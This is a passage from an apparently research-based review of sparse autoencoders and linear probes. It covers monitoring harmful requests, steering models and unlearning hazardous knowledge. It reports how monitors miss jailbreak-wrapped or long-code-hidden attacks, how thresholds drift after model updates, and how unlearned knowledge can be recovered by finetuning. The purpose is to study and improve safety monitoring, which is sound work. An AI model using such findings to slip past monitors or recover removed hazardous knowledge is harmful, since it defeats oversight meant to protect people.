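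A ReLU or JumpReLU latent, like a linear probe, scores an activation by a weighted sum of its coordinates. Training fits only the probe's weights to the labels, so on text like the training examples, a single latent can at best equal the best linear probe. The latent may do better on unfamiliar text, because a probe may rely on accidental patterns in the labelled examples, such as a difference in formatting between the harmful and harmless ones, whereas the SAE is trained without the labels.

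A request has many tokens, so the monitor also needs a rule for combining their scores. It can use only the last token's score, average all the scores, or take the highest one.

### DeepMind's study of harmful intent

Smith and colleagues expected sparse probes to do well on unfamiliar text. They thought harmful intent would be a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, and that a probe limited to a few latents would be less able to learn coincidental patterns in the training data.

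The probes' training data included harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and harmless instructions for ordinary tasks from Alpaca. The out-of-distribution test used other sources, including harmless prompts that sound toxic. The researchers also put some harmful requests inside jailbreaks and others inside instructions that made the overall request harmless. Four jailbreaks and two such instructions appeared in training, and two new ones of each kind appeared only in the out-of-distribution test. The dataset had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples. The labels recorded what the user wanted, regardless of whether the model would refuse.

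The study measured AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. At layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 out of distribution. Single latents could not fit the training data, and groups of latents fitted it but performed worse on the new prompts. Finetuning the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap.

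Training the probe on x̂ instead of x lowered its score by 0.0018 on familiar prompts, but by 0.048 on the out-of-distribution set. With the finetuned SAE, the drops were 0.0024 and 0.039. A drop from 0.999 to about 0.95 means the probe ranks a harmless prompt above a harmful one about once in 20 pairs instead of once in 1,000. A team that tested only on familiar prompts would have concluded that the reconstruction kept nearly everything the probe needed.

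The linear probe's near-perfect score is partly due to careful data preparation. The researchers had used SAE latents to find and remove formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples, which helped the linear probe too. Probes trained on less careful data can fail on unfamiliar requests. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven models. The probes were over 98% accurate on familiar data but caught only 0% to 30.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, which they had not been trained on. When the team made harmful requests harmless but kept their phrasing, the probes still flagged 63% to 92% of them. Rewording these harmless requests fixed most of the errors, so the probes had largely learned to detect phrasing rather than harm. A linear probe is a strong baseline only if its training data include harmless prompts that look harmful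 and harmful prompts that look harmless.

### A test on 113 datasets

SAEs might work worse for harmful intent than for other concepts, so Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. The tasks included judging whether a headline ran on the front page and whether one sentence follows logically from another. They compared probes on 16 or 128 SAE latents with five standard classifiers trained on raw activations, mainly in Gemma 2 9B.

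With so many methods and datasets, an SAE probe will sometimes win by luck. To allow for this, the researchers selected the method with the best validation score on each task and then measured its score on the test data. They did this with and without SAE probes among the available methods. With plenty of balanced data, adding SAE probes lowered the average test score slightly, and the procedure selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks.

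SAEs had a better chance when the labels were poor, because a few meaningful latents might then be a safer guide than thousands of raw coordinates. The study tried four such conditions:

| Condition | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
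| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No advantage over logistic regression |
| Shifted test data | New languages, altered names or harder versions, on 8 tasks | Often worse than logistic regression |

For the last two conditions, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, a standard linear probe.

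One failure under shift was easy to trace. A latent for the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 after the researchers translated the prompts into French, because it did not fire on the French phrase. Its description was accurate for English, so checking only the text it fired on would not have revealed the problem. The researchers also removed latents whose descriptions seemed irrelevant to the task. On two tasks this raised the AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the shift had lowered it. The remaining latents were relevant but did not detect the concept in its new form.

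Some studies have reported better results for SAEs. In October 2024, Anthropic researchers wrote on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's interpretability site, that SAE classifiers could be competitive with classifiers on raw activations at detecting harmful prompts about bioweapons. The SAE classifiers used each latent's highest value across the tokens of a prompt. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that SAE probes of this kind beat probes on raw activations.

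Kantamneni and colleagues think weak baselines explain part of this advantage. Taking the highest value makes sense for a latent, which is zero unless it fires, but much less sense for a raw coordinate, which usually has no meaning of its own. They tried a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to:

score = Σₜ aₜ (v · xₜ)

The learned-attention baseline reads each token's activation along one learned direction and combines the results using weights that add up to 1 and depend on a second learned direction. SAE probes that used the highest value across tokens beat probes that read only the last token on 19.6% of datasets. When the learned-attention baseline was added to the comparison, the SAE probes won on 8.7%.

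SAE probes can still outperform other probes on particular tasks. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes SAE probes that detect personal data in text handled by the Japanese firm Rakuten's AI agents. The probes were trained on synthetic examples and generalized to real data much better than other probes. This is a company's account of one task, but a team with labelled data can reasonably try both kinds of probe and keep the better one, though the evidence is against expecting that to be the SAE probe.

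### A slower way to compute the latents

SAE probes could lose because sparse descriptions are bad for detection, or because SAEs find bad sparse descriptions. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tried to separate these explanations. An SAE's encoder estimates every latent's strength in a single step. Classical sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for each activation:

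minimise ½‖x − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

W is the dictionary, and the second term is the L1 penalty. The method starts with z at zero and improves it over many small steps. To learn the dictionary, it alternates between updating the strengths and updating W.

The researchers trained classifiers on the resulting strengths for eight text datasets. On Gemma 2 2B, sparse coding averaged 95.79% accuracy, compared with 95.62% for raw activations and 94.63% for a TopK SAE. Sparse coding beat the SAE on all eight datasets and raw activations on six. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, it scored 92.38%, and the other two tied at 92.21%. A later corrigendum changed how the Gemma table presents uncertainty and highlights the best scores, but did not change the paper's conclusions.

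On Gemma, the gain over raw activations is less than 2 correct answers per 1,000, which would rarely justify the extra computation. These tests also used familiar data, so they do not show that sparse coding would have helped with DeepMind's new jailbreaks. But they do show that sparse descriptions can keep the information a classifier needs.

The case for better performance on unfamiliar data comes from theory and artificial data. If many concepts share a small space, linear methods, which add up coordinates, may not be able to separate them. For a million concepts with 100 active at once, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that non-linear methods could recover the concepts from about 920 dimensions, while linear methods would need about 20,000. Many language models have a few thousand dimensions, which is between these two figures. The estimates are rough because they leave out unknown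 constant factors.

In the artificial tests, some pairs of concepts never occurred together in training. If concepts 1 and 2 always appeared together, a probe for concept 1 could rely on concept 2 and fail when concept 1 appeared with concept 3. With up to 500 concepts, sparse coding was 92% accurate on new combinations, compared with 83% for a linear probe. Given the true dictionary, sparse coding reached about 97%. Using sparse coding's slow method with an SAE's dictionary barely helped, because the SAE's directions were wrong. With more than 500 concepts, sparse coding also failed to learn a good dictionary and fell behind the linear probe. Better dictionaries might therefore make better monitors, but nobody yet knows how to learn them at the scale of a language model.

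### What the gap says about SAEs

Sam Marks, who led the research on SHIFT described below, objected to treating DeepMind's result as a verdict on SAEs. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable latents, with nothing missing, might not yield sparse probes that generalise much better than ordinary probes. In his view, the experiment tested the idea that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which could be false however good the SAE is.

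A comment on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the 113-dataset study, gives reasons why probes on even a perfect SAE might do worse than probes on raw activations. The model may not represent the target concept at the layer being tested, or at any layer, or the target may be a mixture of many smaller concepts. In either case, a probe on raw activations can combine hundreds of weak clues, which a probe on 16 latents cannot do.

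Neel Nanda, who co-authored both the DeepMind and the 113-dataset studies, replied that a slightly worse score would have been acceptable, but that such a large gap implied the SAE had not found the right concepts. Either harmful intent is not one of the model's own concepts, or the SAE failed to learn it. Nanda thought both explanations counted against SAEs because people care about detecting harmful intent, but he added that members of the DeepMind team disagreed about how much weight to give the result.

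Marks's argument is convincing for probes on a few latents, but it does not explain the loss from probing the reconstruction. That probe could use every latent, and a perfect SAE would have no reconstruction error, so the 0.048 drop is evidence of a defect in the SAE itself. Barin-Pacela and colleagues' artificial tests also support Nanda to some extent, because the true dictionary beat a linear probe on new combinations. But the target in those tests was always one of the dictionary's concepts, and harmful intent may not be one.

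This dispute matters for deciding whether to keep trying to improve SAEs, but anyone who only needs a working monitor can ignore it and use whichever method performs best.

### When the labels cannot isolate the concept

All these comparisons depend on examples that separate the target concept from everything else, which are sometimes impossible to collect. Suppose a company trains a model using human ratings, and every answer that pleased the raters was also what they really wanted. No probe trained on those ratings could reliably distinguish "does what people want" from "looks good to people", because both concepts would have the same labels.

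SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming) uses an SAE to deal with this problem. Marks and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tested it on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it could score perfectly by detecting gender alone. The method then had four steps:

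1. Find the latents that contribute most to the classifier's accuracy. There were 67.
2. Have a person look at what each latent responds to and decide whether it is relevant to the job. The researchers judged 55 irrelevant, such as latents that promote female-associated words.
3. Set the irrelevant latents to zero.
4. If desired, retrain the classifier on the same biased data with those latents still off.

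The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Applying the method required no labelled examples of male nurses or female professors.

A simpler method later did just as well. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* describes deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies and training an ordinary linear probe on the result. In the table, gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The worst group is the combination of job and gender, out of four, on which the classifier is least accurate.

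| Method | Job accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on biased data | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Gendered words deleted | 93.7% | not reported | 89.2% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The word-deletion result comes from a probe at layer 1 of Pythia-70M. At layer 4, the layer SHIFT's classifier used, deletion gave 86.5%. Someone without balanced data would have had no direct way to know that layer 1 was better. But the post also shows that SHIFT was mostly removing words. Of the 55 irrelevant latents, 10 are at the model's input, where activations represent little more than individual tokens. Switching off only those 10 gave 85.6% job accuracy, close to the 88.5% from switching off all 55.

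Marks accepted the criticism. The experiment had shown that SHIFT worked as intended, since switching off the latents removed most of the gender information, but not that SHIFT works where deleting words would fail. Marks was unsure whether it would. SHIFT can, however, reveal an accidental pattern nobody had noticed, whereas a person has to know about the gender pattern before deleting gendered words.

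Later research has not settled the question. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) had already turned SHIFT into an automatic benchmark, much like the SCR test that Chanin found unreliable. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) still compares its method with SHIFT on Bias in Bios, but does not include word deletion as a baseline. A convincing test would need a pair of concepts that no list of words can separate, such as honesty and the appearance of honesty. The idea behind SHIFT is still the best argument for using an SAE to detect a known concept, but it applies only when better examples are out of reach, and a team with weeks to interpret latents could often use that time to write them.

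### Rare harms and false alarms

Suppose 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful, and a monitor catches 99% of harmful requests while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. In a million requests, 100 are harmful and the monitor catches 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 false alarms. Its precision is therefore

99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

About 99 of every 100 flagged requests are harmless. Catching the last harmful request would hardly change this. To make half of the flags correct, the team would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000.

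On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the same monitor would have a precision of 99%. The precision of a latent or probe therefore means little unless the test set has a realistic proportion of harmful requests or the calculation corrects for the difference.

AUROC can hide the same problem. Suppose a monitor ranks 0.1% of harmless requests above every harmful one and orders all other pairs correctly. Its AUROC is 0.999, the same as that of DeepMind's linear probe. But if 100 requests in a million are harmful, the monitor has to flag about 1,000 harmless requests before it catches any of them, so its precision is at most about 9%. A monitor that instead ranks 0.1% of harmful requests below every harmless one also has an AUROC of 0.999, yet it can catch 99.9% of harmful requests with no false alarms. Teams should compare monitors at the false-alarm rate they can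 tolerate.

Developers who deploy monitors design them around this limit. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes research behind the probes Google uses to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. When choosing thresholds, the researchers counted a false alarm on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as a missed attack. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tests a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 at a threshold that refuses 0.1% of ordinary chats. The probe resisted attacks almost as well as a separate classifier built from a small language model, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. A low false-alarm rate on ordinary chats may therefore not hold for users whose legitimate work closely resembles the harmful requests.

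A second check on flagged requests can greatly improve precision. If a slower classifier also catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and its errors are independent of the first monitor's, both will flag about 98 harmful and 100 harmless requests. Precision rises from 1% to about 50%. Errors are rarely fully independent, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that a probe and a separate classifier make more independent errors than two separate classifiers do. Kramár and colleagues used their probe for the clear cases and sent the uncertain 8% to a language model. The combination had a lower error rate than either alone, though the estimates had wide uncertainty.

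### What a monitor needs

A monitor needs high sensitivity to one concept at a very low false-alarm rate, on text of the topics and lengths it will be used to check. Kramár and colleagues hid attacks in prompts that were mostly computer code and close to a million tokens long. A linear probe that averaged over all the tokens missed 99% of the attacks because the harmless tokens diluted the signal. Another, which took the highest value of a moving average, missed only 1.7% but flagged 13.6% of harmless long prompts. The design they chose uses the highest-scoring short stretch of text and learns which tokens in it to weight most. It missed 3.0% of the attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts.

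The threshold also needs checking whenever the model changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then updated the models. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 main comparisons and reached 15.1% in the worst case. The AUROC never moved by more than 0.006, so a check of ranking alone would have missed the problem. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts, which required no new labels, returned the rate to its target in all nine comparisons from the first half of the study. A monitor built on an SAE would need the same check, and its latents could also change in meaning, since the SAE learned from the old model's activations.

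Absorption and reconstruction error are serious flaws here because both can make a monitor miss harmful requests. A monitor doesn't need a complete dictionary or latents that steer the model, and instability matters only if someone retrains the SAE. A linear probe on the raw activation avoids all of these flaws, so a team with good labels should start with one. An SAE monitor is worth using if it catches more harmful requests than the probe at the same false-alarm rate, on test data not used to choose the latents.

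## Steering a model and removing knowledge from it

Steering changes a model's activations, whereas a monitor only reads them, so a latent used for steering has to do more than fire on the right text. Increasing its activation must also move the model's output towards the concept it is labelled with, without ruining the rest of the response. Removing knowledge requires moving the output away from a concept, and this has proved harder.

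### How to steer with a latent

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use a common procedure that repeats five steps on every token:

1. Run the model up to the SAE's layer and encode the activation x as a list of strengths.
2. Decode the strengths to get the reconstruction x̂, and compute the error term e = x − x̂.
3. Set the chosen latent's strength to a fixed value α and leave the other strengths alone.
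4. Decode the edited strengths and add e back.
5. Pass the result to the next layer and let the model continue.

Setting a latent's strength to α and restoring the error term changes the activation x to x + (α − z)d, where z is the latent's original strength and d is its direction. If the latent was off and α is 200, the edit adds 200d. Some studies skip the encoder and add a fixed multiple of d to every activation.

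The steering strength has to be chosen carefully. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) used a latent for hair to steer a Gemma 2 model as it continued the words "She saw a". A low strength had no visible effect, a moderate one made the model write about a girl in a crowd with messy hair, and a high one made it repeat the word "hair" over and over.

### The AxBench comparison

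*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE steering with prompting, finetuning and several kinds of steering vector on two layers of Gemma 2 2B and two of Gemma 2 9B, with 500 concepts for each layer. The concepts came from the automatic labels for Gemma Scope latents on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing latents, so every concept had a latent that was supposed to represent it.

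For each concept, the steered model responded to ten ordinary instructions at 14 strengths. Five instructions served to choose the best strength and the other five to measure the result. Each response got the score that Wang and colleagues later adopted, the harmonic mean of a language model's 0-to-2 ratings for the concept (c), the instruction (i) and fluency (f):

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

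In one of Jørgensen and Hansen's tests, a model steered with an alcohol latent correctly translated "good evening" into French, then advised the user to drink responsibly. The response scored 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.5. In another, a model steered with a China latent recommended Beijing when asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama. That response scored 0 for the instruction and so 0 overall.

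The table shows scores averaged over the four layers. The detection column comes from a separate test in which each method had to identify passages containing the concept.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT finetuning | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA finetuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
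| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoRA trains small additions to the model's weights, and LoReFT trains small edits to its activations. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one direction to both detect a concept and steer the model. Difference in means takes the average activation on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. A language model generated the examples for these methods, up to 144 per concept.

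SAEs did badly at both detection and steering, but for partly different reasons. Using labelled examples to choose a different latent fixed most of the detection problem, because the new latent fired on the right passages, but it steered no better than the original. The gap was wider for linear probes, which were nearly the best at detection and almost the worst at steering. A probe only has to separate two sets of activations, and the direction that separates them best may not be one the model uses to produce the concept.

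Wu and colleagues blame the SAEs' poor results partly on Neuronpedia's automatic labels, which often describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. If a label is wrong, the benchmark gives the latent a low score for failing to produce a concept it never represented.

### Choosing latents by their effect

Arad and colleagues replied that many of the latents AxBench used could not steer the model. People usually choose a latent by looking at the text that activates it. Arad and colleagues give each latent an input score and an output score, both based on the 20 tokens it promotes most, which they find by projecting its direction onto the model's vocabulary. The input score is the share of the latent's top activating tokens that are among these 20. For the output score, they amplify the latent while the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure how far the best-ranked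 of the 20 tokens rises in rank and probability. Computing the output score requires one run of the model per latent and no labelled examples.

Few latents have both a high input score and a high output score. One that fired on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Strong steering with it made the model repeat "school", as though the preceding word were "primary". The hair latent had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. High input scores were typical in the first half of the model's layers, and high output scores were typical in the last third.

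Arad and colleagues then reran AxBench on Gemma 2 9B, with and without a filter that removed latents with an output score below 0.1.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, AxBench's original result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with the filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

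The filter produced about 70% of the improvement at layer 20 but only 25% at layer 31. The rest appeared before any filtering. Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an inconsistent judge could explain that earlier gain, and either would make AxBench scores from separate studies hard to compare.

The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose latent failed the test, while the averages for prompting and finetuning include all of them. The filtered averages therefore measure how well SAE steering works when a usable latent exists, and filtering does not help someone who needs to steer toward one of the excluded concepts.

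Other ways of choosing latents may work better. In Wang and colleagues' tests, choosing latents by their effect on next-token confidence gave higher steering scores than choosing them by output score. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that combining similar latents works better than choosing them by statistics alone, which would make sense if SAEs split concepts across several latents.

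### Labels from tagged data

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the labels with topic tags, such as "baseball", that users had given their questions on 11 Stack Exchange forums. For each latent, they measured the share of each post's tokens on which the latent fired and looked for the tag that this share predicted best. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with low output scores, then kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. They tested each pair at 20 steering strengths on 20 instructions.

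On Gemma 2 9B, latents from several forums steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, which scored about 0.6, while AxBench's SAE scores were below 0.2. Prompting still scored higher, and its scores also rose, possibly because the tags were simpler concepts than Neuronpedia's labels. SAE steering came close to prompting on the concept rating alone, so most of the remaining gap came from fluency and following instructions. The method did not transfer well to Llama 3.1 8B with the Llama Scope SAEs.

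Bad labels seem to explain a large part of sparse autoencoders' low scores on AxBench, but the experiments do not isolate their share. The latents chosen by the new method steered better than random latents even when both kept their Neuronpedia labels, so some of the gain came from using better latents. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference. Jørgensen and Hansen also say that, unlike AxBench, they set a separate strength for each latent. But Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for each concept in AxBench, so this is unlikely to explain much of the gain.

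The improvement requires a lot of labelled data. Each tag needs at least 50 posts, and setting the strength takes 400 rated responses per latent. With that much data, a team could train a LoRA or ReFT-r1 instead. The SAE's remaining advantage is that one tagged dataset can label many latents at once.

Labelled data probably helped here, though it had not helped steering in AxBench, because the two studies searched in different ways. Wu and colleagues started from a given concept and took the latent that detected it best. Jørgensen and Hansen searched the whole dictionary for the pairs that matched best, whatever their topic. Their result shows that an SAE contains some latents that steer well, but not that it contains a good one for the concept a user needs.

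### Why a latent may detect a concept without producing it

A latent always adds the same direction to the activation, but its effect on the output depends on the later layers, which also respond to the rest of the text. Adding the same direction can therefore have different effects in different sentences.

Hoang and colleagues distinguish latents tied to concepts, such as the country a city is in, from latents tied to functions, such as copying an earlier word. A copying latent should favour "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so its effect on the output has no fixed direction. Their removal experiments support this prediction.

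Among 239 cases of latents selected on copying, rule-following and translation tasks, only 3 changed the logits in one consistent direction. But removing nine of these latents together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4% on a task where the prompt assigned labels to groups of words. Removing nine similarly active latents left accuracy at 93.6% on average. Among latents tied to facts, only 25 of the 10,632 with enough data changed the logits in one consistent direction, although between 14% and 36% had some simpler structure, depending on the type of SAE.

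Steering towards a topic could still work despite this result. A latent for France might favour "Paris" in one sentence and "French" in another, and the text would still be about France. Hoang and colleagues also removed latents at their natural strength, in one layer of one model, whereas steering usually adds a latent at far greater strength. The result gives us more reason to doubt that one fixed direction can control a function, such as copying or applying a rule.

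### Reading a steering vector through an SAE

*Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* gives two reasons why it is misleading to interpret a steering vector from another method by encoding it with an SAE and reading off the active latents. A researcher might try this, for instance, with a refusal vector made by difference in means.

An SAE can misrepresent a steering vector for two reasons. First, the vector is unlike the activations the SAE was trained on. Subtracting one average activation from another cancels whatever the two sets of activations have in common, but the SAE's offsets and thresholds were fitted to whole activations. Second, an SAE cannot give a latent a negative strength. Suppose a vector is a − b, where a and b are the directions of two latents at right angles. The vector promotes the first concept and suppresses the second. The SAE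 can represent a but not −b, so the researcher doesn't see the suppression, and steering with the reconstruction loses it.

Encoding the original activations and then subtracting the average strengths would avoid both problems, though it would still miss anything in the error term.

### Removing knowledge

Unlearning means making a trained model lose particular knowledge while keeping the rest. The usual test is WMDP, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, on which guessing gives 25%. Researchers check for side effects with MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. They often compare their method with RMU, which finetunes the model so that hazardous text produces activations in a random direction.

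Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) found in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* that setting latents to zero was not enough to remove knowledge. One latent in Gemma 2B fired on text about evolution and natural selection. Setting it to zero left the model over 99% confident in the right answer to a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. Setting it to about −20 whenever it fired made the model equally confident in a wrong answer.

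Setting a latent to a negative value removes its contribution and adds a large push in the opposite direction. That push could work by disrupting the model rather than by targeting the knowledge. To test this, Farrell and colleagues used the original latents to decide when to intervene but pushed along the directions of random latents. This worked much less well in Gemma 2 2B, so the directions mattered there, but it worked just as well in the older Gemma 2B, which suggests that the SAE served mainly as a detector in that model.

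With 10 to 20 latents, the method removed a large share of the hazardous answers from Gemma 2 2B, but it lowered MMLU scores more than RMU did. The knowledge also stayed in the weights, so anyone who could run the model without the edit could recover it.

Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, reduced the side effects by editing only when a whole prompt looks relevant. They measure the share of tokens on which any chosen latent fires and edit if it exceeds a threshold, set so that about 95% of ordinary texts fall below it. On biology questions that Gemma 2 2B had always answered correctly, accuracy fell to 29.6%, compared with 50.0% for RMU and 59.2% for Farrell and colleagues' method. Accuracy stayed above 99% on MMLU questions that the model had always answered correctly. Without the threshold, strong edits removed the knowledge but also lowered MMLU accuracy.

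This success depends on detection as much as on steering, because a hazardous prompt that stays below the threshold gets a normal answer. In a harder test on BBC news articles, the model's knowledge of the articles fell by 98.5%, but its ability to recite them fell by only 44.2%. When Muhamed and colleagues finetuned the model on the hazardous questions, it relearned the answers more slowly than a model treated with RMU, but the protection still weakened.

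In *CRISP*, Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) change the model's weights instead. They find latents that fire much more on hazardous text than on related harmless text, then finetune the model so that those latents stay inactive on the hazardous text. Other parts of the training loss keep the model's activations on harmless text close to their original values. The table shows the results for biology on Llama 3.1 8B.

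| Model | Hazardous biology | Ordinary biology | MMLU | Fluency (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 1.24 |
| RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% | 0.56 |
| CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% | 0.77 |

CRISP did less damage than RMU on every measure, but fluency on biology prompts still fell by more than a third. Choosing latents by what they fired on rather than by their labels also helped. One latent CRISP found had a label about flowers but also fired on text about viral replication, and another had a label about financial crises but also fired on text about poisoning and terrorism.

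Ashuach and colleagues warn that traces of knowledge may remain spread across the model's activations where the chosen latents would not show them, so an inactive latent does not prove that the knowledge is gone. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) looked for such traces with latents that separate people and things a model knows from those it does not. Some earlier unlearning methods weakened the "known" latents without strengthening the "unknown" ones, which suggests that the model still recognised the target.

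Narrow knowledge is harder to remove than broad knowledge such as hazardous biology. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, tried to make models forget individual authors while remembering others with similar biographies. Using ordinary SAE latents damaged the knowledge to be kept almost as much as the knowledge to be removed. The training loss helps explain why. If concept j has average squared size E_j and the SAE captures a fraction C_j of it, the reconstruction loss is, under simplifying assumptions, the sum of E_j(1 − C_j) over all concepts. In one model, the main directions of the background activations had 329 times the squared size of the main directions left in the target activations once the background was removed. At that ratio, capturing another 1% of the background reduces the loss over three times as much as capturing the whole target.

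Zehavi and colleagues therefore trained a new SAE with an extra objective that trains latents to respond similarly to different wordings of facts about one author and differently to other text. With this SAE, they removed knowledge of individual authors much more selectively, and the method was competitive with RMU. They subtracted the chosen latents from the original activation to avoid adding reconstruction error.

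Random latents are a useful control here too. In *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions was 26.8% after finetuning to suppress 64 selected latent directions at each of three layers, and 30.2% when random latents from the same dictionary were used instead. Using the selected latents therefore lowered accuracy on these questions by only 3.4 points more than using random ones, and MMLU accuracy was 1.4 points lower.

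### Which flaws matter for edits

Steering requires that changing the latent produce the intended behaviour in the contexts where people will use it, and leave other behaviour unchanged. Neither a label nor a good detection score can establish this. It has to be tested by changing the latent, measuring the effect on the model's output, and comparing the result with that of a prompt that asks for the same behaviour.

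If a latent passes testing, many of the SAE's other flaws are harmless. It doesn't matter that the dictionary lacks thousands of other concepts. Adding the error term back cancels the reconstruction error. Low sensitivity does no harm, because the edit sets the latent's strength whether or not it would have fired. Instability matters little, because a team can save the tested direction and never retrain the SAE.

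Most of these flaws matter again when the goal is to remove knowledge. An edit that acts only when a latent fires will miss the cases where absorption keeps it from firing, and knowledge in the error term or in other latents can survive. Testing can show that a model answers fewer hazardous questions, but showing that the knowledge is gone would require finding every place where the model stores it, which none of these methods guarantees. The difference matters most to a developer who releases a model's weights, because anyone with the weights can switch off an edit made at run time or finetune the model until the knowledge returns.

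## Finding concepts nobody specified in advance

SAEs have done better when the user starts without a concept in mind, like the social scientist studying headlines, than in monitoring, steering and unlearning, which all begin with a chosen concept.

### The argument for discovery

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, the revised version of their 2025 paper, argue that this difference explains much of the conflicting evidence about SAEs. Their argument has four premises:

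1. SAEs have lost to simpler methods on tasks where a concept is the input, such as "Does this text mention dogs?"
2. They have done well on tasks where a concept is the output, such as "Which concepts predict engagement with a headline?"
3. An SAE supplies a list of candidates that is short enough to search and precise enough to be informative.
4. People can check each candidate afterwards, so an unreliable latent does less harm.

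"Unknown" here describes what the researcher knows. Everyone is familiar with surprise, but a researcher may not know that it predicts clicks.

The fourth premise matters most for the flaws of SAEs. Suppose a latent suggests that surprising headlines get more clicks, but it fires on only half of the surprising ones. The researcher can have a language model label every headline for surprise, then test whether those labels predict clicks, without using the latent again. A monitor that relies on the same latent has no relabeling step, so it misses half the cases.

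In their 2025 title, Peng and colleagues told readers not to use SAEs to act on known concepts. In the 2026 version, they drop that advice and acknowledge better results on such tasks, including Arad and colleagues' work on steering. They also give newer examples of discovery, including one in which researchers used an SAE to find that human raters often preferred toxic responses. They now accept that some readers will find the division between known and unknown concepts too strong. This concession is sensible, because the first two premises only describe a pattern in published results, and the pattern has exceptions.

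### From headlines to hypotheses

The best-developed example is HypotheSAEs, which Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. (The same two researchers led both papers, so the argument and its main evidence are not independent.) One of their datasets came from Upworthy, a website that showed visitors different headlines for the same article at random. The task was to find out which properties of a headline predict more clicks. The method has five steps:

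1. An embedding model turns each headline into a vector of 1,536 numbers that represents the whole text.
2. The researchers train TopK SAEs on these vectors. For headlines they used two, with 256 and 32 latents.
3. A regression predicts which of two headlines won from the latents' strengths. An L1 penalty on its coefficients sets most of them to zero, and the researchers adjust the penalty until 20 latents remain.
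4. GPT-4o compares texts on which a latent fires strongly with texts on which it fires weakly, and proposes three names. The researchers keep the name that best separates 200 sampled texts.
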